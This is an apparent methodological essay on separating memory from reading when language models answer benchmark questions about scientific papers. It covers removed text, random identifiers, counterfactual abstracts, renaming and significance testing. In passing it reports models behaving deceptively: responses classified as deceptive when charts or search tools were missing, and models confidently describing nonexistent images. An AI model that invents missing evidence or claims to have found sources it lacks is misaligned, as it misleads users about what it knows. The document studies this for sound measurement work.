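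A better control would be a model of similar size and ability with an earlier training cutoff. Lu and Setiawan cite earlier work that trained models only on text available up to a given date. The same approach could help interpret a high random-identifier score on a benchmark of papers, such as o4-mini's on CGBench, where the prompt still names the variant. The experimenter would run the random-identifier condition on the newer model and on a similar one whose training ended before the papers came out. Both models would also answer questions about papers too recent for either to have seen, to allow for any remaining difference in ability.

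Suppose the newer model scores 0.70 on the benchmark with random PMIDs and the older one 0.64, while on the very recent papers they score 0.66 and 0.63. The newer model leads by 0.06 on papers it may remember and by 0.03 on those too recent for it to remember. If the two sets of papers are equally difficult, the 0.03 difference between these leads is an estimate of how much of the 0.06 comes from the newer model recalling papers from the names in the query.

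## What else changes when the paper is taken out

Replacing a paper with a PMID also shortens the prompt and leaves instructions that refer to a missing text. Both changes can affect the score regardless of what the model remembers. They mostly affect F − T, the difference between the full-text and true-identifier scores. They have less effect on T − R, the difference between the true-identifier and random-identifier scores, because those two prompts differ only in their digits.

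### Instructions for a paper that isn't there

In the CGBench prompt, Queen and colleagues tell the model to classify a PubMed article based on the evidence in it, and to answer with only an evidence code and an explanation. They kept this prompt when they replaced the article's text with its PMID, so the required format left the model no way to report that the paper was missing. It could refuse, answer from what it knew about the variant, or make up a paper and classify that. They report precision and recall for these runs but not the number of refusals.

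Refusals lower T and so make the drop look larger. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, show how large the effect can be. They gave six models 140 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and allowed "unanswerable" as a reply. The models got the relevant text, no text, or the text belonging to a random other question. These are GPT-4o's results:

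| Text supplied | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant text | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0% | 97.9% |
| None | 48.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% | 89.5% |
| Text for another question | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o's score fell 49.3 points when the text was removed, mostly because it declined to answer 64 of the 140 questions. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that it had been reading than its size suggests. It answered the other 76 questions and got 68 right (89.5%). If it had guessed on the 64 by tossing a coin, it would have scored about 71% overall. The 89.5% is probably too high as an estimate for all 140 questions, since GPT-4o presumably declined the ones it was least sure of.

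When given random text, GPT-4o stopped declining BioASQ questions and got only a third of them right. Four of the other five models also scored between 33% and 35%, as they would if they nearly always gave the same answer. Wen and colleagues report a shift towards "no". Yet on PubMedQA, another set of biomedical questions, all six models declined more than 90% of the answerable questions when given random text. Some of the "no" answers on BioASQ may therefore have been misclassified refusals. The scoring program looked at the first words of each reply, so it might have counted "No, the text doesn't mention this" as a "no".

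An experimenter can guard against this by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately in every condition. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a convenient format for this, where every reply has one field for the decision to answer or abstain and another for the answer. Replies that don't fit the format need a separate count, because marking them wrong also makes the drop look larger.

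### How readily a model declines

Models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer. On *FanOutQA* (2024), a benchmark whose questions require information from several documents, GPT-4 refused 44% of questions when it had no documents, while GPT-4-turbo refused 5%. Comparing their scores without documents would partly measure this difference in caution.

Developers can also train models to say when something is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes removing important content from users' requests and rewarding the model for saying that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. OpenAI classified 87% of the older model o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. If this behavior carries over to missing papers, a newer model's score could drop more than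 an older one's when the paper is removed, even if the newer model reads no better and remembers no less.

The wording of the prompt may matter just as much. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a 2026 pilot study, gave two models reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a similar instruction raised abstention from 12% to 78% in a condition where the supplied text gave no proper basis for an answer, and correct answers fell from 57% to 7%.

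A benchmark that tells models to use only the paper will tend to produce a large drop even if they remember a great deal, since they may refuse to answer without it. The instruction can also keep memory from showing up in T − R, because a model that refuses with both the true and the random identifier scores the same with each. One check is to rerun both identifier conditions with an instruction that allows answers from general knowledge. If T rises much more than R, the original instruction was keeping the model from using what it could recall from the identifier.

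### Invented contents

A model may also respond as though it had the missing document. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

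Models that acted as though a missing image were there still scored surprisingly well. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1, for example, got 44% of 1,042 microscopy questions right without the images and about 62% with them. These benchmarks use images rather than papers, but a model without the paper could presumably invent an experiment to justify an answer it got from the query. Answering this way raises both T and R compared with refusing, so it makes F − T smaller.

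Invented results can be skewed toward one answer. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent scans and other medical images, it named diseases far more often than it reported nothing wrong. If a model similarly tended to invent evidence that genetic variants are harmful, it would do well on any benchmark where most of the correct answers are "harmful", even if it remembered none of the papers.

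Telling the model that the document is missing and asking for its best guess also changes the score. When Asadi and colleagues tried this with images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that a model told to guess becomes more conservative and stops using subtle cues in the questions. That explanation is uncertain, but because accuracy fell, the experimenter should run the identifier conditions with and without this wording and report both scores. The experimenter should also ask for a short explanation with each answer and count how many describe findings that weren't in the prompt. When the prompt includes the true identifier, the model might be remembering those findings rather than inventing them, so someone has to check them against the paper.

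Missing input can make a model fail to finish. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 sometimes looped until it reached the output limit when it wasn't given the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore used a lower setting for the runs without images than for those with them. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on selected datasets, but an experimenter who has to change a setting should change it in every condition.

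### A much shorter prompt

A paper can add ten thousand tokens or more to a prompt, while a PMID adds only a few. Removing the paper takes away evidence, but the shorter prompt may also make the rest of the task easier. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length by placing filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. In one version they masked the filler, so that the model processed only the facts and the question, with a long gap between them. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU still fell from 62.8% to 41.7%.

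Results varied more among larger models. When the researchers added 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained about six points on school mathematics problems. The Claude model they tested fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of Claude's replies were probably refusals or had the wrong format.

Real documents can lower scores more than blank filler does. On *FanOutQA*, most models scored lower when they could retrieve documents than when they answered from memory. As long passages filled the prompt, the models summarized the last passage instead of answering the original question. Length thus tends to lower F and shrink the drop, so a model that depends on the paper but handles long prompts badly can appear to be answering from memory. This may partly explain why o4-mini did worse on CGBench's coarsest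 codes with the paper than with the PMID.

An experimenter can check for this by shortening the full-text prompt while keeping the evidence. In one of Du and colleagues' experiments, the model first copied out the relevant parts of a long prompt and then solved the problem from the copy alone. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. If a similar step raises F on a benchmark of papers, the original drop understated what the text contributes. Queen and colleagues' short summaries worked about as well as the full papers for GPT-4o and Llama 4, which suggests that length did little to lower those two models' scores on the exact codes.

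### Looking the identifier up

If a model uses a search tool to look up the PMID, T rises even if the model has no memory of the paper. T − R rises too, because a search for the random PMID finds only an irrelevant abstract. Unlike the other side effects, this can make a model with no memory of the papers appear to recall them from their PMIDs.

OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing enabled by default, while many API requests do not use it. It is therefore safer to use the API with no tools attached and to log every call. The experimenter can also give the model only the PMIDs of a few papers published after its training ended and ask for their titles. If the model gets these right, it must be looking them up.

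Removing a search tool altogether is better than blocking it, because a model with a blocked tool might claim to have found the paper and invent its contents. In OpenAI's tests with deliberately broken browsing tools, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

### The unusual-input objection

A more general problem with deleting part of an input is that the model's prediction may change only because the input is now unlike those it was trained on. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) discuss this in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* for tasks such as natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They reject the test of deleting the first sentence to see whether the model uses it. The model was built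 to receive two sentences, so its prediction on one may not show how it treated the pair.

To fix this, they replace the first sentence with the first sentence of another, randomly chosen example. The input again has two parts, but they are unrelated, so the correct label is nearly always "neutral". For each example the model did not originally label "neutral", the researchers make five such swaps and count how often the prediction changes. They also checked samples of 50 from each of ten datasets by hand and found that the prediction should change for between 92% and 100% of the swaps.

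The objection is weaker for today's chat models, which handle far more varied prompts than the classifiers in most of those experiments. It still partly applies and may explain why GPT-4o did worse than blind guessing on CGBench's coarsest codes when given random PMIDs.

### Another paper of similar length

A benchmark of papers can use the same remedy by replacing the paper with an unrelated one of similar length. In the ZKD7 item, the model would get the question about Arg212Ter followed by the full text of the paper on soil bacteria. The prompt stays about as long and its instructions still refer to a real document, but it no longer contains the relevant evidence. If the normal prompt includes the paper's PMID, as CGBench's does, the PMID has to change too.

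The score in this condition is U. In the invented test of 200 papers, F was 0.85, T was 0.70 and R was 0.66. If U is 0.74, the model does better with an unrelated paper than with a random identifier, so the missing text was probably lowering its score for reasons unrelated to evidence, and F − T overstates what the paper contributes. If U is 0.58, the unrelated paper is probably distracting the model or making it refuse. If U is also 0.66, the side effects are either small or cancel out. A random identifier alone can't distinguish these cases, because R and T both use a short prompt without the paper.

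An unrelated paper is not a neutral background for measuring memory, however. In 2022, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, in *DisentQA*, trained language models to give two answers to each question, one from a supplied passage and one from memory. The answer from memory should not depend on the passage. They tested three versions, trained on different mixtures of examples, on 1,365 questions with an empty passage and with a random one:

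| Training examples besides ordinary passages | Memory answers correct, empty passage | Memory answers correct, random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Altered passages | 20.7% | 13.9% |
| Empty and random passages | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| All of these | 31.1% | 30.2% |

The random passage lowered accuracy in all three versions, by 1 to 7 points. The version trained on empty and random passages was also supposed to answer "unanswerable" when asked what the passage said. It always did so for empty passages but only 36% of the time for random ones. In about a fifth of its failures, it took an answer from the random passage. These models are old and had special training, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. But the results show that a model can respond differently to missing evidence depending on how the experimenter removes it.

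More recent models can ignore an irrelevant text when told to. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, instructed four models to use the document if it was relevant and otherwise answer from memory. When given "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and asked for the capital of France, the models generally answered "Paris". OLMo-3-7B, one of the four, failed to respond as expected in 18% to 19% of the runs with irrelevant facts, mainly because it refused to answer. These documents were one sentence long, so a full paper may well be harder to ignore.

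### Choosing the unrelated paper

A model given a paper on soil bacteria may refuse at once because the paper is clearly irrelevant, but a model given a paper on another variant of the same gene may mistake that paper's result for the answer. *CLADE* (2026) compared medical reference pages that covered only the broader category in a question with pages that didn't mention that category. With the related pages, three small models answered wrongly 16 to 20 percentage points more often and declined to answer 27 to 32 points less often.

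Much of that gap may come from the questions rather than the pages. With no page, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, declined 32% of the questions paired with related pages and 59% of those paired with silent pages. That 27-point gap is nearly as large as the 28-point gap with the pages. Experiments that compare different kinds of replacement paper should therefore use the same questions for each.

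The replacement paper must also not happen to contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether a text contained enough information to answer a question, and the model was right in 93% of 115 difficult cases. A similar check, with a person reading a sample, could screen replacement papers. A correct answer alone does not show that the replacement contained the answer, since the leading models tested in the same study were right 35% to 62% of the time even when the text was insufficient.

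A more laborious option is to keep the original paper and delete only the evidence. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) removes every passage needed for the answer and repairs the connecting words left behind. For ZKD7, this would mean removing the 4% figure and every sentence that depends on it. The paper stays on topic and nearly as long, so the model is less likely to refuse because the paper doesn't match the question. A separate version keeps the evidence and adds paragraphs from another paper, matched in length, section type and broad topic, to measure how much irrelevant text distracts the model.

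With any of these replacements, the benchmark needs an answer option such as "the paper does not address this", because neither "yes" nor "no" is correct when the paper is about soil bacteria. The experimenter can count how often a model switches to that answer, as Elazar and colleagues did with "neutral". But a model could pass this test by checking only whether the paper is about ZKD7 and, if so, repeating a remembered answer. It would switch when given the soil bacteria paper without ever having used the 4% figure.

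## Whether a model that can answer from memory does so with the paper in front of it

The model answers without a paper in both identifier conditions, so a high score there means it could have answered many of the benchmark's questions without reading anything. It may still work from the paper when it has one, just as a student who could guess half the answers in a reading test from the questions alone may still read the passage. Anyone who uses identifier scores to explain a benchmark score assumes that the model approaches the task the same way with and without the text. Some of the clearest evidence on that assumption comes from natural language inference, the task of labelling how two sentences relate.

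### Models that can do without half the input

SNLI, a common dataset for this task, has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair is an image caption, and crowd workers wrote the second to fit a given label. The workers fell into habits. According to Elazar and colleagues, for instance, words such as "no" and "sleeping" often appeared in sentences that contradicted the caption. A model can learn these habits and do well without seeing the caption.

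Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa once on pairs of sentences, the first of which was a caption, and once on the second sentences alone. The version trained on whole pairs labeled 91% of the test pairs correctly. The version trained on second sentences alone labeled 70% correctly, when guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. A model can therefore label many pairs without the caption, but these two scores don't establish that the full version mostly ignored the captions.

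They then tested the full version directly. They collected pairs that simpler models had labelled correctly, mostly ones where the second sentence seemed to give the label away, and rewrote the caption so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the caption described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second sentence described her riding it in a desert. Rewriting the caption to place the girl and her ox in the Sahara turned the second sentence from a contradiction into a supported statement. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would keep giving the old label and get most of the edited pairs wrong.

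RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related dataset. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, but only 42% when a neutral pair had become a supported one, so it was far from perfect at using the new captions. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on half the input suggests a model might be ignoring the other half, but doesn't prove it.

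Elazar and colleagues tested far more models and datasets by swapping in unrelated sentences, and their results were more mixed. Some models did rely on one half of the input, depending on the task and the dataset. GPT-3 became more accurate with more worked examples in its prompt, but also less likely to change its answer after a swap. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model relies more on its input.

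Researchers have run similar tests on today's models with multiple-choice questions. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) found that 12 models often beat random guessing when they saw only the answer options. To check whether the models also ignored the questions when they had them, Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 paired questions. The questions in each pair had the same two options but different correct answers, so a model that ignored the questions would get half of them right. The 12 models ranked almost the same on this set as on the original questions (rank correlation of about 0.9). No model seems to have relied on the options much more than the others did, but if all 12 relied on them equally, the ranking might not have changed.

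A model without the text may also guess at what is missing, which it has no reason to do when it has the text. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave reasoning models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions and told them to use any strategy necessary. GPT-5 got up to 55.7% of a set of school science questions right. The researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three of the models and found that the models sometimes guessed the missing question and then answered it. On the science questions, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers cannot rule out that some of these guesses were memories of the benchmark. Similarly, a model with only a variant's name and a PMID might work out what such a paper probably found,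 and never do so when it has the paper.

### Why a low score does not clear a benchmark

If models score at chance level without the paper, it is tempting to conclude that the benchmark requires reading. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, designed a dataset for which that conclusion would be false. They added one code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair and chose the words so that the combination determined the label:

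| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | Supports | Neutral | Contradicts |
| First sentence has C | Contradicts | Supports | Neutral |
| First sentence has E | Neutral | Contradicts | Supports |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can learn the nine combinations of code words and get every label right without understanding either sentence. Removing one code word would then cause a very large drop in accuracy that had nothing to do with comprehension.

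Feng and colleagues also found a weaker pattern of this kind in the real SNLI. A model based on BERT, another language model of that period, got 70.1% of the pairs right from the second sentence alone. Adding just the last noun of the caption raised this to 74.6%, which removed about 15% of the errors (4.5 of 29.9 points). For the sentence "The young boy is crying", the added word was "camera", which doesn't help anyone judge whether this boy is crying, but the model switched its answer to "contradicts". In the three most similar training pairs, the caption also mentioned a camera, the second sentence had a child crying, and the label was "contradicts".

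A benchmark of papers could contain a similar pattern. Suppose the correct answer is usually "yes" when the variant in the question appears in the paper's title and "no" when it appears only in a table. With a PMID in place of the paper, the model has no title to check, and without the question, it has no variant to look for. Given both the paper and the question, it could get most answers right without looking at any results. F − T would then be large, which would look like evidence that the model had read the paper.

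A model may also remember a paper from its text but not from its PMID. If it recognizes the ZKD7 paper from the abstract and recalls the experts' verdict, its right answer counts towards F but not towards T. The difference between F and T, which is supposed to measure reading, then partly measures memory.

### Text that contradicts memory

These problems are hard to solve while the paper and the model's memory of it lead to the same answer, but counterfactual text can make the answers differ. In the ZKD7 paper, an experimenter could change the enzyme activity from 4% to 96% of normal, along with every sentence that depends on it. A model that works from the text should then answer "no", while one that repeats what it remembers will still answer "yes". This is a more direct test than removing the paper, because the model still has a paper in its prompt. It also avoids most of the side effects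 of deletion, because the question and instructions stay the same and the length hardly changes.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated such edits for questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and counted how often it now gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. The memorization ratio is

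original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose that in the invented test of 200 papers, a model answers 170 correctly. The experimenter edits those 170 papers so that the correct answer changes. The model now gives the new answer for 136, gives the original answer for 17 and declines to answer for 17. Its memorization ratio is 17/(17 + 136), or 0.11.

The ratio leaves out the 17 refusals. A model that gave 16 new answers and 2 original ones and declined the remaining 152 would also score 0.11 (2/18), although it rarely used the edited papers. The share of other answers therefore has to appear next to the ratio.

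Longpre and colleagues trained the language model T5 on Natural Questions, a set of questions with supporting passages, and then replaced the answers in the passages with different ones. Among responses that gave either the original or the replacement answer, the share giving the original was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in it. On the training questions, this share rose from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest. Models trained with less relevant passages gave memorized answers more often, and adding edited passages to the training data lowered the share from 29.5% to 2.6%. Training can evidently change how often a model answers from memory instead of from the text, so old figures are a poor guide to current models.

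Editing can cause errors even when nothing conflicts with memory. When the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", T5 gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of those answers were correct but worded differently, and the strict scoring counted them as wrong. An experimenter who edits papers could include a similar control, for example by changing the 4% to 5%, which should not change the answer.

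If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a model that misreads the edited paper gives the same answer as one that repeats a memory. A model's error rate on the original papers roughly indicates how often to expect misreading.

### Cancer trials with reversed results

In a July 2026 study of 250 cancer trials, Windisch and colleagues both used counterfactual text and removed text. The trials had appeared in seven major medical journals between 2005 and 2023, so the models had probably trained on accounts of many of them. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had a single primary endpoint, the main outcome its investigators would use to judge the treatment. The models had to reply "POSITIVE" if the trial had met this endpoint and "NEGATIVE" if it had not.

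To reverse a result, the researchers rewrote the sentences about the primary endpoint and changed as little else as possible. All 250 abstracts needed changes in their results and conclusions, but only 13 titles needed any. The table gives the accuracy of the three models in the five conditions, with the reversed outcome as the correct answer in the last two:

| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
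|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and reversed abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Gemini got 88% right from the titles and 96% with the abstracts. It also got 98% of the reversed abstracts right, when sticking to its answers from the titles would have got only about 12%, so it was using the abstracts. Someone who had run just the first two conditions might have concluded that it hardly needed the abstracts and probably didn't use them much.

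A model can easily follow a reversed abstract if it has no memory of the trial, so the most informative trials are those for which it could already give the original answer. The published figures allow a rough upper limit on how often a model kept that answer after reading the reversed abstract. Gemini answered about 218 trials correctly from their titles and made about 5 errors on the reversed abstracts. Even if all 5 errors were among the 218, it kept the original answer for only about 2% of them. The same calculation gives about 1% for GPT-5.2 and 5% for Claude. Some of the correct answers from titles must have been guesses, not memories, but with limits this low, it is very unlikely that these models usually repeat what they remember about a trial when its abstract is in the prompt.

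GPT-5.2 and Gemini were slightly more accurate on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones. This may be because the editing made the results clearer. Some of the original abstracts didn't report the primary endpoint clearly, so the annotators had to consult the full paper or the trial's protocol. Windisch and colleagues acknowledge that edits can leave unnatural phrases or inconsistencies that a model could exploit, and suggest having people review the texts without knowing which ones are edited.

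### Whether the DOI pulled the models back

Adding the original DOI to a reversed abstract gives the model a cue for the real result. This did not change GPT-5.2's accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of the other two models by about one point each. Windisch and colleagues interpret this as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text.

That is possible, but it rests on very few answers. One percentage point is about three of the 250 trials, and a few answers could change from one run to the next because the researchers used default settings with no fixed random seed.

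The direction of Gemini's errors also doesn't fit recall very well. If the DOI had triggered recall of the real outcomes, Gemini should have made more errors on both kinds of reversed trial. Judging by the published rates, it made about four more errors on trials that the researchers had changed from failure to success, and about one fewer on those they had changed from success to failure. So it answered "NEGATIVE" slightly more often, and it had also leaned towards that answer when it had only the DOI. Claude's few extra errors were on both kinds of trial, which fits recall a little better.

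The study also has no random-identifier condition. Even if the DOI-only scores are meaningfully above chance, they may reflect what a DOI reveals about the journal and year rather than memories of particular trials. Windisch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose two controls, swapping DOIs between trials and making up DOIs with the same publisher and year.

They also note that they tested only one yes-or-no task and did not test whether models would decline to answer. Their prompts contained abstracts rather than full papers. A full paper is much longer, and a model that has trouble finding the result in it might rely on memory more often.

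Two other recent experiments suggest that models usually follow the supplied text when it clearly contradicts what they learned in training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compared texts that models generated from true facts with texts they generated from altered ones. The judge model that agreed best with human raters scored the texts from altered facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. The effect was three to four times as large with a different judge model, so studies that rely on a model for scoring can exaggerate the effect of the conflict. The facts concerned local Czech and Slovak knowledge, which the models may not have learned well.

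*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B medical evidence in which the word "toaster" replaced the name of a treatment. The researchers had trained a simple classifier to tell medical treatments from other words by the model's internal activity. Once "toaster" had appeared about six times, the classifier consistently placed it among the treatments. This is one word in one small model, but it shows that text can displace well-established knowledge, and that a model that always follows the text will do so even when the text is nonsense.

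### Renaming inside the document

Renaming the people, places or drugs in a document should keep a model from using its memory of the document, whereas reversing a result makes that memory misleading. The drop in accuracy after renaming is an estimate of how much familiarity helped the model while the document was in the prompt. Reversing the abstract can't provide this estimate.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced names in reading passages with other names or arbitrary strings, and models of three types did worse on all five datasets. *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asks questions about whole novels, which models may have encountered in training along with summaries and discussions. To make it harder to answer from memory, the annotators gave main characters and other prominent entities unrelated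 names. However, a benchmark that contains only the renamed novels can't show how much memory would have helped.

MemoReason, the September 2026 benchmark by Tighidet and colleagues, measures this by pairing each real document with ten invented versions. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, if a real document reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented numbers must also add up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.30% with the invented ones. Its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a large relative increase, but it kept nearly all of its accuracy when every familiar name and number was replaced.

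The models' wrong answers rarely repeated the remembered fact, but that may be because the invented names had removed the cues. In one experiment, the researchers therefore kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. They report a "shortcut rate" of 2.84% for Claude on reasoning questions. This rate is an average over all the questions, with a question that Claude never got wrong counted as zero, so it is not the share of wrong answers that were remembered facts. Claude gave 307 wrong answers to 300 questions with ten versions each, and the reported average is compatible with a share anywhere from about 3% to 28%. Even 28% would be only about 85 of 3,000 answers, so Claude repeated the remembered fact in fewer than 3% of all its answers, although the names that could have prompted it were still there.

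It is less clear that accuracy falls because the model can no longer use what it remembers. It may instead fall because invented names such as "Velanthor" are harder to keep track of. If memory were the cause, accuracy might drop more on documents whose names appear more often in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is searchable, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). How often a name appears is only a rough indicator of what a model knows, so this result doesn't settle the cause.

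Changing only the names may not be enough, either. On 400 questions whose answers stayed the same in every version, replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only the numbers and dates made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-35B's score fell by 4.5 points with new numbers and dates but showed no clear drop with new names. An experimenter who renamed the gene in the ZKD7 paper but kept its measurements might therefore miss part of the effect of familiarity.

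Six of the seven models tested on partly changed documents were least accurate when at least half, but not all, of the details were invented. Claude scored 91.88% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.30% with all of them replaced. Mixed documents may be harder because they contradict the model's training data about the real names that remain. The differences are all under one point and could be noise. If the effect is real, a reversed abstract would be a slightly harder test than a completely invented one, since everything in it except the result is true.

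Familiar names can matter more in other tasks. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models can recognize mock politeness in scenes with dialogue. The researchers renamed the characters but kept the dialogue and plot. Four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, while the fifth, CPR, kept its overall accuracy. In principle, a reader could work out who is being insincere from the scene alone, so the losses suggest that the four models had also been drawing on what they knew about the characters.

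### Evidence that is subtle or missing

A model can pass the reversed-abstract test by finding the one sentence that reports whether the trial met its primary endpoint, without judging whether the data justify it. Windisch and colleagues note that their edits created direct and obvious conflicts, but that users may supply evidence that is incomplete or subtly contradicts itself. *HealthContradict*, a 2026 study of conflicting biomedical information, draws a similar contrast between the explicit, simple contradictions in synthetic datasets and the implicit, complex ones in real-world datasets.

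Memory can affect the answer more when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the ZKD7 paper found 30% of normal enzyme activity in one experiment and 70% in another, and never called the variant harmful. A model that remembers the experts' verdict might give more weight to the 30% result. Its answer would then depend on memory even though it had read the paper carefully. Such a paper also has no single sentence that could be reversed to test for this.

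A graded version of the test could detect this kind of influence. The experimenter would write copies of the paper with activities of 4%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 96%, make a second set with an invented gene name, and note where the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no" in each set. If the model still answers "yes" at 60% for the real gene but switches to "no" at 40% for the invented one, its memory of the real gene is probably affecting how it uses the evidence. Both sets would need the same type of variant, so that a clue like "Ter" appears in both or neither.

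When a paper lacks the evidence, a model might fill the gap from memory. A third of the questions in MemoReason ask for information that the document doesn't contain, and the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. Models that fill such gaps from memory should do better on these questions when the document is invented, because they have nothing to remember. Tighidet and colleagues found only a few barely significant differences between the real and invented versions, in both directions. But their prompt told the models to use only the document and gave them the exact words for declining to answer. Windisch and colleagues' prompt allowed only "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", so a model given an abstract with no result would have to guess or answer from memory.

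## How to measure a drop and when it is large enough

Most identifier experiments use a few hundred items, and many of the differences they find are only a few points. A different selection of items, or another run of the same model, would have given slightly different scores, so a small difference may be due to chance.

### The standard error of a difference

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the researchers drew a new set of similar items. For a share p of right answers among n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 0.70 on 200 papers has a standard error of 0.032. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 0.64 to 0.76.

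When two scores come from different items, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

When they come from the same items, it is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the item scores in the two conditions. An item that is easy with the true PMID is usually easy with a random one too, so r tends to be positive and the error smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired version for comparing two models on the same questions. The same reasoning applies to one model under two conditions.

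In the invented test of 200 papers, the model scored 0.70 with the true PMIDs and 0.66 with random ones. Suppose the individual papers came out like this:

| | Right with random PMID | Wrong with random PMID |
|---|---|---|
| Right with true PMID | 126 | 14 |
| Wrong with true PMID | 6 | 54 |

The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.047 under the formula for independent scores, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.13. Under the paired formula, the standard error is 0.022 and the interval is from −0.003 to 0.083. Pairing more than halves the standard error because 180 of the papers had the same result both times.

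McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same items, uses only the other 20 papers. These split 14 to 6. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the true PMIDs helped.

### Which CGBench differences exceed the noise

Queen and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.03 for the full-text tertiary scores of the three models in their PMID experiment, but none for the scores with PMIDs. The table below uses 0.03 for those too, which is slightly cautious because scores closer to zero usually have smaller errors. The correlation between conditions can't be calculated from the published averages, so the table uses the formula for independent scores.

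| Tertiary precision | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full text minus true PMID | 0.231 | 0.044 | 0.145 to 0.317 |
| GPT-4o, true minus random PMID | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.014 to 0.180 |
| Llama 4, true minus random PMID | 0.051 | 0.042 | −0.032 to 0.134 |
| o4-mini, true minus random PMID | 0.042 | 0.042 | −0.041 to 0.125 |

GPT-4o's drop of 0.231 is more than five standard errors, far too large to be noise. o4-mini's gap of 0.042 is only one standard error. If true and random PMIDs were equally useful to o4-mini, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

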